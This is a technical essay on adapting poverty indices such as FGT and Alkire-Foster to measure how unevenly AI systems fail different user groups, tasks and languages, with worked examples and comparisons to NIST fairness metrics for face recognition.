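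If the chatbot's evaluator sets the line at 0.80 for nurses and 0.95 for patients, a score of 0.76 is a gap of 0.05 for a nurse and 0.20 for a patient. The patient then adds 16 times as much to severity. The index can still be split by group, but each group's contribution is its share of a total in which shortfalls are measured against different lines. In Kenya, the regional lines had a common meaning in calories. For the chatbot, the evaluator has to justify treating a fall of one fifth below the patients' line as equally bad as a fall of one fifth below the nurses'.

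Separate lines don't fully account for the stakes. A score of zero is a gap of 1 for everyone, so a useless answer counts the same for a nurse as for a patient. And if a nurse and a patient have equal gaps, one more point for the nurse lowers severity by about a fifth more than one more point for the patient, because each shortfall is divided by the group's line and the nurses' line is lower. Weighting each group's index by how much harm a failure does would solve both problems, but the evaluator would have to say how many times worse a missed diagnosis is than a repeated query.

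The lines also have to be based on what people need, not on what the system can achieve. Otherwise a developer could set a lower line for a dialect because it is hard to transcribe, and its speakers would no longer count as failed.

In 1992, in a paper on poverty among families of different sizes, Atkinson showed how to compare two distributions when people agree only on the order of the groups' needs. Number the groups from the neediest to the least needy, and suppose that at every score, losing a point does at least as much harm in a needier group. Compare the two versions of the system for the neediest group alone, then for the two neediest groups together, and so on until the comparison includes everyone. Version A is at least as good as version B if

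$$\sum_{k=1}^{j} w_k F_k^{A}(t) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{j} w_k F_k^{B}(t)$$

for every *j* and every line *t* up to the highest that anyone would choose. Here *w*ₖ is group *k*'s share of the users, which must be the same for both versions, and *F*ₖ(*t*) is the group's incidence with the line at *t*.

To see why this works, let *v*ₖ(*t*) be the harm of losing a point at score *t* in group *k*, and let *D*ₖ(*t*) be the difference between *F*ₖ under A and under B. At each score, the difference in total harm is

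$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k D_k = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (v_j - v_{j+1}) \sum_{k=1}^{j} w_k D_k, \qquad v_{K+1} = 0$$

Given the order of needs, every *v*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ₊₁ is zero or positive. So if none of the running totals is positive, the whole sum can't be positive, whatever the exact sizes of the *v*ₖ.

Suppose half of the chatbot's users are patients and half are nurses, and an update changes the shares of users below each line as follows.

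| Line | Patients, before and after | Nurses, before and after | Everyone, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10%, 6% | 4%, 6% | 7%, 6% |
| 0.70 | 20%, 14% | 10%, 14% | 15%, 14% |
| 0.80 | 30%, 22% | 20%, 26% | 25%, 24% |

The update makes things worse for nurses at all three lines, but it helps patients and lowers the share for everyone together. If the same is true at the lines in between, anyone who thinks errors harm patients at least as much as nurses should prefer the update, without needing to say how much more. If the nurses had lost more than the patients gained, the last column would have risen, and the choice would depend on how much more errors harm patients than nurses.

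### Before publishing a total

An evaluator can check the assumption in this order:

1. Before seeing any results, agree on the line for each group and the order of their needs with people who belong to those groups.
2. Have fluent speakers regrade a random sample of answers from every group, and report how far the judge's scores differ from theirs in each. A judge's record in English is not enough. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that relied on such a record or reported a single reliability figure for all languages.
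3. Test translated questions for differential item functioning, and have speakers inspect the ones that shift. Correct bad translations and keep questions that reveal a real weakness.
4. Report each group's base rate and kinds of error, and use the reweighted comparison to see whether the mix of cases explains its gap.
5. Run several types of prompt, chosen in advance, and report the results for each.
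6. Recalculate the total using the largest errors that the earlier checks leave plausible, and see whether the verdict changes.

The speech model that Kolluri and colleagues pruned illustrates the last step. Suppose mistakes in the reference transcripts inflate the measured WER for Black speakers by the same amount before and after pruning. Correcting them would not affect the change in depth, as long as the group stayed above the 20 percent ceiling. Severity would still be worse after pruning unless the mistakes accounted for more than about 6.6 of the group's original 27.2 percentage points. Checking a modest sample of transcripts should reveal an error that large.

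If the ranking of the versions holds up under these checks, the evaluator can publish a total, with the lines and any weights used to compute it. The evaluator should publish only the group profiles if nobody has checked the grading for some group, if plausible grading errors could reverse the ranking, or if the verdict depends on a weight for the stakes that nobody will defend. Each profile should give the group's size, line, three indices and known grading error. Readers can still compare a group's results across versions, provided that the questions and the judge stay the same and the judge's errors don't depend on the version.

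## Combining tasks and rating scales

Which of two failures is worse can depend on whether they are measured by accuracy or by errors. Suppose a system scores 0.80 on task 1, where the line is 0.90, and 0.42 on task 2, where the line is 0.50. As shares of the required accuracy, the gaps are 0.11 and 0.16, so the failure on task 2 is worse. The same lines allow error rates of 10 percent on task 1 and 50 percent on task 2, and the system's error rates are 20 percent and 58 percent. These exceed the allowed rates by 100 percent and 16 percent, so by this measure the failure on task 1 is worse.

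| | Line | Score | Shortfall | As a share of required accuracy | As a share of permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Task 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Accuracy and error contain the same information, and the shortfall is the same number of points in both, but it is divided by *z* for accuracy and by 1 − *z* for error. This choice can't change a ranking when there is a single line, as in the speech example, but it can when there are two. Switching from accuracy to error multiplies each gap by *z*/(1 − *z*), which is 9 for task 1 and 1 for task 2.

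The choice of scale can determine which version a developer releases. Suppose the old version passes task 2 but scores 0.80 on task 1, and the new version passes task 1 but scores 0.42 on task 2. If the gaps are measured as shares of required accuracy, depth over the two tasks is 0.056 for the old version and 0.080 for the new one. If they are measured as shares of permitted error, depth is 0.50 for the old version and 0.08 for the new one.

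### Why only a count avoids the problem

No redefinition of the gap can be consistent with measuring failure both as a share of required accuracy and as a share of permitted error. A third task with a line at 0.862 and a score of 0.724 would have a gap of 0.16 of the required accuracy, the same as task 2, and an excess of 100 percent of the permitted error, the same as task 1. An index consistent with both measures must give the third failure the same weight as each of the other two, so those two must also have equal weight. Such a linking task exists for any two failures, so the index must count every failure the same, as incidence does.

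Foster and Shorrocks proved a closely related result for incomes in 1991. They showed that among subgroup-consistent indices, only the headcount and its transformations are both relative and absolute. A relative index stays the same when every income and the poverty line are multiplied by the same number, and an absolute index stays the same when the same amount is added to all of them. The FGT formula used so far is relative, and the version that doesn't divide by the poverty line is absolute.

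They also found that the FGT family has an advantage over other subgroup-consistent families. If the line stays fixed, the relative and absolute versions of an FGT index rank any two distributions the same way, which is true of no other such family. An evaluator can therefore use either version within one task with one line, but the choice can change the ranking when the evaluator adds up tasks with different lines.

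Word error rate (WER) makes combining tasks even harder. Tavares (2026) notes in *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* that dividing a shortfall by the line makes sense only on a scale with a natural zero. WER has a natural zero at its good end, where a transcript contains no errors, but none at its bad end, because it can exceed 100 percent. With the ceiling at 20 percent, a WER of 130 percent gives a gap of 1.375 if the divisor is the required accuracy (80 percent) and 5.5 if it is the permitted error (20 percent). The largest possible gaps for a question-answering task with an accuracy line of 0.80 are 1 and 4, so one bad transcript can add more to a total than answering every question wrong.

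On a multiple-choice test, the zero point could also be the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 with four options. An evaluator might then divide task 2's shortfall by the distance between 0.25 and the line. This makes the gap 0.08/0.25, or 0.32, twice its earlier value.

An evaluator who can estimate how much harm an extra error does on each task needs none of these divisors. If an extra error does the same harm on both tasks, and people use them equally often, the evaluator can add the shortfalls of 0.10 and 0.08. If the harm or the use differs, the evaluator can first multiply each shortfall by the harm per error and the number of requests. Without estimates of harm, it is safer to report the tasks separately, or to check that the conclusion is the same with either divisor.

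### Ratings

Ratings are harder to add up, even for a single task. Suppose people rate a system's answers from 1 to 5 and the line is 4. In group A, 20 percent of users get an answer rated 1. In group B, 50 percent get an answer rated 3. Everyone else in both groups gets at least a 4. As a fraction of the line, the gap is 3/4 for a rating of 1 and 1/4 for a rating of 3, so depth is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.150 for group A and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for group B. The system seems to serve group A worse.

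But the numbers only give the order of labels such as useless, poor, fair, good and excellent. They don't show that the step from useless to poor is as large as the step from fair to good. Someone could just as well code the five labels as 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. Group A's depth then falls to 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.100, while group B's stays at 0.125, and the system now seems to serve group B worse.

Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, call a poverty judgment meaningless if a recoding that keeps the order can reverse it. Comparisons of severity fail this test too. Severity is 0.113 for group A and 0.031 for group B, but coding a rating of 1 as 2.8 lowers group A's figure to 0.018, below group B's. Incidence is 0.20 for group A and 0.50 for group B under every coding that keeps the order.

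Incidence stays the same under every coding only because it counts a useless answer and a fair one alike. An evaluator can recover some of the lost information by calculating incidence at each possible line. The share of answers rated below 2 is 20 percent in group A and zero in group B, and the shares rated below 3 are the same. The share rated below 4 is 20 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. If one group had first-order dominance over the other, its depth and severity would be equal or lower under every coding, and the evaluator would not need to choose a coding. Neither group dominates the other here, so the order of the ratings is not enough to determine which group is worse off.

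To decide which group fares worse, someone has to judge how bad a rating of 3 is compared with a rating of 1. Tavares describes a class of measures by Seth and Yalonetzky (2021) that makes this judgment explicit. The measures multiply the share of people in each failing category by a weight, which is larger for worse categories. If a rating of 1 has a weight of 1 and a rating of 3 has a weight of *w*, group A scores 0.20 and group B scores 0.5*w*, so the groups tie when *w* is 0.4. Treating the ratings as ordinary numbers implicitly set *w* at a third, and the recoding raised it to a half. Asking users whether a fair answer is at least 40 percent as bad as a useless one is much easier than asking them whether a rating scale has equal steps.

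Scores that look like real quantities can have the same defect. Alkire and Foster (2019), in *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement*, point out that even income and years of schooling have a built-in scale that may be wrong for judging gains and losses. Accuracy is similar. With the line at 0.90, a score of 0.70 has twice the shortfall of a score of 0.80, but only about 1.7 times the shortfall on the log-odds scale that the Rasch model uses for ability.

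### Depth from rank order

Another approach is to take the weights from the data. Tavares proposes a "positional" gap that measures how far down the ranking a failed unit is:

$$s(x) = \frac{1 - F(x)}{1 - F(x_{\min})}$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of a reference population with a rating of *x* or lower, so the numerator is the share with a higher rating. The denominator is the share with a rating above the lowest anyone received, which gives the worst-off unit a score of 1. Units at or above the line score zero. Like depth, the index is an average over all units.

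If groups A and B are the same size and together form the reference population, 10 percent of users have a rating of 1, 25 percent have a rating of 3 and 65 percent pass. A rating of 1 gets a score of 1, and a rating of 3 gets a score of 0.65/0.90, or 0.72. The index is 0.20 for group A and 0.36 for group B under every coding.

Tavares proves that this is the only possible score, up to the choice of maximum, if depth is the sum of the results of comparisons with one other person at a time. The comparisons must treat everyone alike, ignore people who are no better off, and be unaffected by recoding. Summing the results is a substantive assumption, because it means that the hundredth person to do better than a user adds as much to that user's depth as the first.

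A bigger drawback for AI evaluation is that the positional gap distinguishes less among failed units as the failure rate falls, because each failed unit scores at least as much as the share of units that pass. If a system fails 10 percent of its users, each failed user scores between 0.90 and 1, whether the answers were nearly good enough or dangerous. The index therefore lies between 0.09 and 0.10, which adds almost no information to the incidence of 0.10.

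The effect appears in Tavares's data from a survey in Malawi. Undernourished children fell only slightly short of the nutrition cutoff, with an average ordinary gap of 0.06, while people deprived in education had an average gap of 0.46. Their average positional scores were nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.86 respectively. Tavares explains that the positional score measures how exceptional a deprivation is in the population and doesn't imply that a rare one does more harm. Across 23 countries, the two measures still ranked people similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.83 among those deprived in at least two of three indicators.

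The choice of reference population matters because, if it is the sample at hand, one user's rating changes how badly off everybody else appears. In Tavares's example, the line is 5 and there are eleven people: five have a score of 1, four have a 2, one has a 3 and one has a 10. The index is 0.59. If the person with a 3 drops to 0 and nobody else's score changes, the others look less badly off compared with this new worst-off person, and the index falls to 0.35.

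An index calculated this way loses monotonicity, subgroup consistency and additive decomposition. If each group is its own reference, a rating of 3 gets a score of 1 in group B because nobody there did worse. An index that covers several tasks can also lose the focus property, because a user who fails one task, but not enough tasks to count as failed overall, can still change other users' ranks.

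Fixing the reference population in advance restores all these properties. If the eleven original scores remain the reference, the person who drops to 0 scores 1, and the index rises from 0.59 to 0.67. An evaluator could use the ratings of a system's first version as the reference for all later versions.

Even then, the index doesn't meet the transfer condition. Tavares gives a reference population where 10 percent of people are at 1, 10 percent at 2, 40 percent at 3 and 40 percent at 4, which is the line. Moving one person up from 1 to 2 and another down from 3 to 2 raises their combined score from 1.44 to 1.78, because the person moving down falls behind the 40 percent at 3, while the person moving up catches up with only the 10 percent at 2. An evaluator who chose severity to protect the worst-off shouldn't replace it with this index.

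### Users who fail several tasks

When each user has several tasks, an evaluator could average the user's scores and set one threshold for the average, but high scores on some tasks can then hide a serious failure on another. Counting a user as failed if the system fails them on any task can classify most users as failed, even when few fail on each task. If a system fails 5 percent of users on each of 40 tasks, and failures are independent across tasks, it fails 87 percent of users on at least one.

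Alkire and Foster's method sets a line for each task and a second cutoff, *k*, for the number of tasks a user must fail to count as failed overall. *H* is the share of users who fail at least *k* tasks, and *A* is the average share of tasks that these users fail. Their product is the adjusted headcount ratio, *M*₀ = *HA*.

Suppose there are four users and four tasks. User 1 fails none, user 2 fails task 1, user 3 fails tasks 1 and 2, and user 4 fails all four. With a cutoff of two failed tasks, users 3 and 4 count as failed, so *H* is 0.5. They fail 2/4 and 4/4 of the tasks, so *A* is 0.75 and *M*₀ is 0.375. *M*₀ also equals their 6 failures divided by the 16 possible failures, leaving out user 2's single failure because it is below the cutoff.

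| Cutoff (*k*) | *H* | *A* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.4375 |
| 2 tasks | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 3 or 4 tasks | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If user 3 starts to fail a third task, *H* stays at 0.5 but *M*₀ rises to 0.4375. Because *M*₀ uses only passes and failures, it avoids the problems with divisors and ratings, and an evaluator can combine a WER, an accuracy and a five-point rating without putting them on one scale. However, a near miss counts as much as a complete failure. Alkire and Foster also define *M*₁ and *M*₂, which multiply *M*₀ by the average gap or average squared gap over the counted failures, but the problems with divisors and ratings apply to both.

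Tasks can have different weights. For example, a medical chatbot's advice on drug doses might get a weight of one half and three less risky tasks a sixth each. With the cutoff at one half, a user counts as failed if the chatbot fails them on doses or on all three other tasks. Alkire and Foster regard the weights and cutoffs as value judgments that should be open to public debate. They recommend testing other cutoffs, which is easy when there are only a few tasks.

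The method can also show which tasks are responsible. Let *H*ⱼ be the share of all users who fail task *j* and also count as failed overall, and let *w*ⱼ be the task's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

$$M_0 = \sum_j w_j H_j$$

In the example, *H*ⱼ is 0.50 for tasks 1 and 2 and 0.25 for tasks 3 and 4. Tasks 1 and 2 each contribute a third of *M*₀, and tasks 3 and 4 each contribute a sixth.

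Alkire and Foster applied this to a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults, with income, health, health insurance and schooling as the four dimensions and a cutoff of two. Hispanic people made up 38 percent of those below the income poverty line but contributed 48 percent of *M*₀. For African Americans, the shares were 20 and 16 percent. The shares differ because *M*₀ also counts lack of schooling and insurance, which made up about two thirds of the Hispanic total and less than half of the African American total. Hispanic people had the highest *M*₀ and white people the lowest at all four possible cutoffs.

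Fixing a task can lower *M*₀ by more than the task's contribution. If the developer of the four-task system fixed task 1 for everyone, user 3 would fail only one task and no longer count. *M*₀ would fall by half, from 0.375 to 0.1875, although task 1 contributes only a third of it. Alkire and Foster therefore call the division by task a breakdown "once the identification step is complete", not a full decomposition.

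### Failures that pile up on one person

*M*₀ doesn't depend on how the failures are spread among the users who count as failed. If users 3 and 4 swap their results on task 3, each fails three tasks, instead of one failing two and the other failing all four, but *H*, *A* and *M*₀ stay the same. Someone who thinks failures are worse when they are concentrated on one person will want an index that drops after the swap.

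Alkire and Foster's 2019 paper raises each counted user's share of failed tasks to a power before averaging. A power of 0 gives *H*, 1 gives *M*₀, and 2 gives what they call the squared count measure. This is the FGT formula with the share of failed tasks in place of the gap. The squared count falls from (0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.313 before the swap to (0.5625 + 0.5625)/4 = 0.281 after it.

However, they prove that no index can both respond to such swaps and break down by task, provided that it treats all users alike. The proof needs only the two users in the example. Compare four arrangements of their results:

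1. The original results.
2. The results after they swap task 3 only.
3. The results after they swap tasks 1, 2 and 4 only.
4. The results after they swap all four tasks.

Arrangement 4 is the original with the two users exchanged, so the index has the same value for both. Arrangements 2 and 3 also differ only by exchanging the users, because in each of them one user fails tasks 1, 2 and 3 and the other fails tasks 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the index is a sum with one part for each task. Every task appears once in its original order and once swapped in arrangements 1 and 4, and the same is true in arrangements 2 and 3, so the two pairs have the same total. Twice the original value therefore equals twice the value after the swap, which means the swap doesn't change the index.

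Which property matters more depends on how the tasks are related. A user who can't get usable transcripts, translations or answers is left with no working alternative, so each further failure may do more harm than the one before. The squared count suits this case. But if the tasks are steps in one job, such as transcribing a call, translating it and then summarizing it, one failed step may ruin the result. Failing all three is then hardly worse than failing one, and concentrating the failures on one person leaves more people with a usable result. In this case, *H* with a cutoff of one is the better measure.

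Datt, who argued in *Distribution-Sensitive Multidimensional Poverty Measures* (2019) for measures that respond to multiple deprivations in the same person, proposed the Shapley method as another way to calculate each task's contribution. The method removes the failures on one task at a time and records how much the index falls at each step. The size of each fall depends on the order of removal, so the method averages over all possible orders, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten tasks. The contributions always add up to the total index.

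Alkire and Foster object that Shapley shares may not mean much. Their example uses the weights of the United Nations' Multidimensional Poverty Index, which gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each, split equally among two, two and six indicators respectively. Two people are undernourished. The first is also deprived in both education indicators, and the second in all six living-standards indicators. Each person's deprivations add up to half of the total weight, and nutrition accounts for a third of that half. But as the power rises, nutrition's Shapley share stays at one third for the first person and tends toward one seventh for the second, because it is one of that person's seven deprivations.

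The two people's shares agree when the power is 1 or 2. For the squared count, the Shapley contribution of task *j* reduces to a simple formula, *w*ⱼ*H*ⱼ*A*ⱼ, where *A*ⱼ is the average share of tasks failed among the counted users who fail task *j*. The figures for the four-task example are:

| | *H*ⱼ | *A*ⱼ | Share of *M*₀ | Share of squared count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 33% | 30% |
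| Task 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 33% | 30% |
| Task 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 17% | 20% |
| Task 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 17% | 20% |

The shares of tasks 3 and 4 rise because the only person who fails them also fails every other task. This doesn't contradict the proof, since a task's contribution now depends on results for the other tasks. That dependence also makes the shares a poor guide to the effect of fixing a task. Fixing task 3 alone would lower the squared count by 35 percent, although its share is 20 percent.

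Alkire and Foster recommend reporting *H*, *M*₀ and the squared count together, with the ordinary breakdown for *M*₀ and the Shapley breakdown for the squared count. The same conflict affects other designs. For example, the Gini-based index in *A rank-dependent multidimensional deprivation index* (2023) responds to inequality but lacks the standard breakdowns by group and by dimension, and needs substitutes for both.

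### What a total across tasks can mean

All these methods assume that the tasks can sensibly be combined. *DEPART*, the May 2026 study of 63 languages, gives some evidence on whether they can. It tested seven open-weight models on nine benchmarks of language understanding and knowledge and six of reasoning, and estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

| Source of variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
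|---|---|---|
| The model's general strength | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| The particular pairing of benchmark and model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Everything else | 19.7% | 41.0% |

The percentages leave out differences in difficulty between the benchmarks, which the statistical model handles separately. On understanding tasks, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. On reasoning tasks, the typical effect of pairing a particular model with a particular benchmark is about 12 percentage points, twice the typical difference in general strength between models. The reasoning set mixes math, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. *DEPART* concludes that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

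Its figures allow a rough estimate of how misleading the average is. Suppose the six reasoning benchmarks are a random sample of many possible ones. Averaging over six shrinks the effect of the pairings from 11.9 points to 11.9/√6, or 4.9 points, while general strength varies by 5.7 points. So about 58 percent of the variance between the models' averages reflects general strength, and the rest reflects the choice of benchmarks. Raising this share to 90 percent would take about 40 reasoning benchmarks, whereas the nine understanding benchmarks already reach 98 percent. With only seven models, all these figures are uncertain, but the contrast between reasoning and understanding is too large to be due to rounding.

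A total across reasoning tasks mostly describes the tasks on the list, and it is useful if the list and its weights match what people do with the system. Suppose 70 percent of the requests to a homework assistant are about math and 30 percent are about reading. The first model fails 10 percent of math requests and 40 percent of reading requests, while the second fails 25 percent of math requests and 10 percent of reading requests. Weighted by use, the first model has the lower incidence, 0.19 against 0.205. With equal weights, the second model has the lower incidence, 0.175 against 0.25. The weights by use fit this product, but a company whose users mostly ask about reading would do better with the second model.

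Differences between languages are more consistent across tasks. After allowing for features such as a language's script and family, the pairing of benchmark and language accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in both sets. Languages with little text online also score lower in both. On understanding, the average score is 0.43 for the least-resourced languages and 0.68 for the best-resourced, and on reasoning it is 0.38 and 0.71. Failures are therefore likely to be concentrated in the same languages, a pattern that Alkire and Foster's method can detect but separate averages for each task can't.

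Uneven benchmark coverage can hide failures. One of the six reasoning benchmarks covers 62 languages, but the other five cover only 6 to 11 each. At least a dozen languages therefore have results on only one benchmark, and probably many more, since the shorter lists overlap. If a language must fail two benchmarks to count as failed, a language with one result can never count, however badly the models do in it. An evaluator should apply the cutoff only to languages tested on the same set of tasks, and list the others as untested.

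## Choosing between these indices and other summaries

Most readers already know several alternatives to an FGT index: the overall mean, the worst group's score, the difference or ratio between the best and worst groups, and two kinds of inequality index, the Gini coefficient and the generalized entropy indices. These can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose a system serves four groups of equal size, and its developer is considering four updates.

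| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Update A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Update B | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Update C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Update D | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Update D raises every group's score, while update C lowers the scores of the two best-served groups and leaves the others unchanged. The table below gives each summary with the line at 0.80 and each group counted as one unit. Higher values are better in the first three rows and worse in the rest.

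| | Current | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Worst score | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Worst score divided by best | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Best score minus worst | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Highest error rate divided by lowest | 9.0 | 44 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 30 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.089 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.047 | 0.073 |
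| Generalized entropy | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Incidence (P₀) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Depth (P₁) | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.075 | 0.031 |
| Severity (P₂) | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0264 | 0.0125 | 0.0039 |

### The mean and the worst group

If *y*ₖ is group *k*'s score and *w*ₖ its share of the users, the mean is

$$\bar y = \sum_k w_k y_k$$

The mean measures how well the system serves a randomly chosen user. It misleads under update A, where it rises by a point even though the worst-served group loses 8 points, because the two best-served groups together gain more than 8. The pruned speech model passed its developers' check in the same way.

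The worst group's score, min *y*ₖ, doesn't require a line, and researchers who want models to work for every group often use this score as their target. Under update B it rises from 0.64 to 0.65, although group 2 loses 25 points and group 3 loses 7.

The minimum is also easy to misread when someone has chosen the best of many versions. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) studies this problem in prompt optimization, where a program rewrites a prompt many times and keeps the version that scores best. Researchers who want a prompt to work for every group often report how much the best prompt raises the lowest group score. That figure depends on both the highest of many noisy gains and the lowest of several noisy group scores.

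They used three datasets. In CivilComments, a language model decides whether online comments are toxic, and the groups are eight identities that comments mention. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another, in ten genres of text. The third dataset has toxic and harmless comments in six languages. The main model was Gemma 3 12B. On each dataset, they compared the initial prompt with 20 to 36 others. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two possible answers.

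The best of many prompts will look better than the initial one even if none of them is actually better. If 36 prompts were no better than the initial one and their measured gains had independent errors with a standard error of 1 point, the best would seem to gain about 2.1 points on average. Real prompts have correlated errors, so Marchenko and Somov estimated the effect by resampling the test examples 4,000 times. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that only noise remained, and recorded the largest gain in each resample. On CivilComments, the best prompt raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected from chance. The gain on MultiNLI was larger than chance could explain. On all three datasets, chance raised the worst group's score about three times as much as it raised accuracy over the whole test.

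The minimum can also hide a real gain. One prompt raised balanced accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst language, by a statistically significant 6.1 points. German then had the lowest score, after a drop small enough to be noise, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. The result also depends on the number of groups. When Marchenko and Somov split the MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of significant gains fell from 17 to zero, although the model's answers were the same.

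Real gains also depended on the model. Four prompts significantly helped the initially worst group with Gemma, but none did so with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of them did significant harm. An evaluator can avoid the shifting minimum by following the group that was worst at the start, or by averaging over the worst quarter of the groups, which is less noisy. An FGT index doesn't depend on which group is lowest, but picking the one of 36 prompts with the lowest severity exaggerates the improvement in the same way. The evaluator still needs an estimate of the gain expected by chance, or new test data for the chosen prompt.

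### Differences and ratios

The difference, max *y*ₖ − min *y*ₖ, and the ratio, min *y*ₖ/max *y*ₖ, both measure how far apart the best and worst groups are. In an example from ISO's standard for biometric systems (ISO, 2024), a system fails to recognize 10 percent of people in one group and 20 percent in another, a disparity of 10 percentage points or a factor of 2.

Neither measure uses the groups in the middle, so both improve slightly under update B. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator divides scores or error rates. Update D helps every group and improves the ratio of scores, but it raises the ratio of error rates from 9 to 30 because the best group's error rate falls from 4 to 1 percent.

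*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) takes the ratio of the lowest to the highest value across all subgroups formed by combining characteristics such as race and gender. In its example, a classifier finds 50 percent of the qualified people in one subgroup and 94.4 percent in another, a ratio of 0.53. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines sets a threshold of 0.80 for the ratio between two groups' pass rates. Because the ratio uses only the lowest and highest values, it is especially sensitive to the very small subgroups that combining characteristics creates.

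Face recognition has the longest debate about such measures. It has two kinds of error: a false match treats two people as the same person, and a false non-match fails to connect two photos of one person. In 2020, the Swiss research institute Idiap proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, and NIST scientists followed in 2021 with the Inequity Rate. If *M* is a group's false match rate, *N* its false non-match rate and *c* the weight on false matches, these are

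$$FDR = 1 - c\,(M_{\max}-M_{\min}) - (1-c)(N_{\max}-N_{\min})$$

$$IR = \left(\frac{M_{\max}}{M_{\min}}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{N_{\max}}{N_{\min}}\right)^{1-c}$$

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested the Fairness Discrepancy Rate and the Inequity Rate on error rates that NIST had published for 126 algorithms and eight demographic groups. They wanted a measure to which both kinds of error contribute sensibly, whose values have recognizable reference points, and which can be calculated even when a group has no errors. Neither measure met all three criteria. False match rates are so low that differences between groups hardly affect the Fairness Discrepancy Rate. If one group's rate is 0.00001 and another's is 0.001, a hundredfold disparity, the difference is still less than 0.001. The Inequity Rate has no upper limit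 and is undefined if any group has a rate of zero. Howard and colleagues proposed a measure based on the Gini coefficient instead.

NIST published a draft report on the problem, IR 8429, in July 2022. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the draft added two more criteria and found that no measure was perfectly suited to the results. The draft's leading candidate was the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Almost all algorithms had values between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, while the values for false matches ran from about 6 to over 300.

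Dividing the highest rate by the geometric mean instead of the lowest rate gives a ratio that depends much less on a single very good result. Suppose nine groups have a false match rate of 0.00001 and a tenth has 0.001. The highest rate is 100 times the lowest and 63 times the geometric mean. If the rate of one of the nine falls to 0.000001, the first ratio rises to 1,000 but the second only to 79. With the ordinary mean, the ratio could never exceed the number of groups, because the worst group's own rate would make up most of the mean.

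NIST reports several summary measures. The tables on its *FRTE Demographics* page, updated in March 2025, give the ratios of the highest rate to the lowest, to the arithmetic mean and to the geometric mean, along with a measure of spread on a logarithmic scale and the Gini coefficient. The 2024 ISO standard, which ISO marked for revision in 2025, uses the ratio to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient to compare more than two groups.

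All these measures have trouble with very low error rates. Biometric Update reports that NIST considered how to avoid rating an algorithm with a near-zero rate for one group and a low rate for another as worse than one that is inaccurate for both. A fixed ceiling solves this. With a ceiling of 0.0001, an algorithm with rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001 passes for both groups, and one with rates of 0.01 and 0.01 fails for both. But depth and severity work badly with a ceiling this low. A rate of 0.01 exceeds it by 99 times the ceiling, and severity squares that figure, so one group can dominate the total. Incidence is safer, or the evaluator could measure the excess in powers of ten, which here would be 2.

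### Gini and generalized entropy

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two randomly chosen users, divided by twice the mean:

$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar y}\sum_j\sum_k w_j w_k\,|y_j - y_k|$$

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the system serves people, from 0 for perfect equality toward 1. Under update C it falls by almost half, although nobody is better served. Like the ratio, it depends on whether the evaluator uses scores or errors. Under update D, the Gini coefficient of the scores falls from 0.089 to 0.073, but that of the error rates, the kind NIST reports, rises from 0.37 to 0.42.

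The generalized entropy indices form a family with a parameter *a*, which can be any number except 0 and 1 in this formula:

$$GE_a = \frac{1}{a(a-1)}\sum_k w_k\left[\left(\frac{y_k}{\bar y}\right)^{a} - 1\right]$$

When *a* is 2, the generalized entropy index is half the variance of the scores divided by the square of their mean. The severity index contains this quantity for the failed units, as *C*²/2. Update B lowers the Gini coefficient but raises generalized entropy, because squaring gives more weight to group 1, whose score is now far above the mean. Anyone reporting that inequality or failure fell therefore needs to say which index they used.

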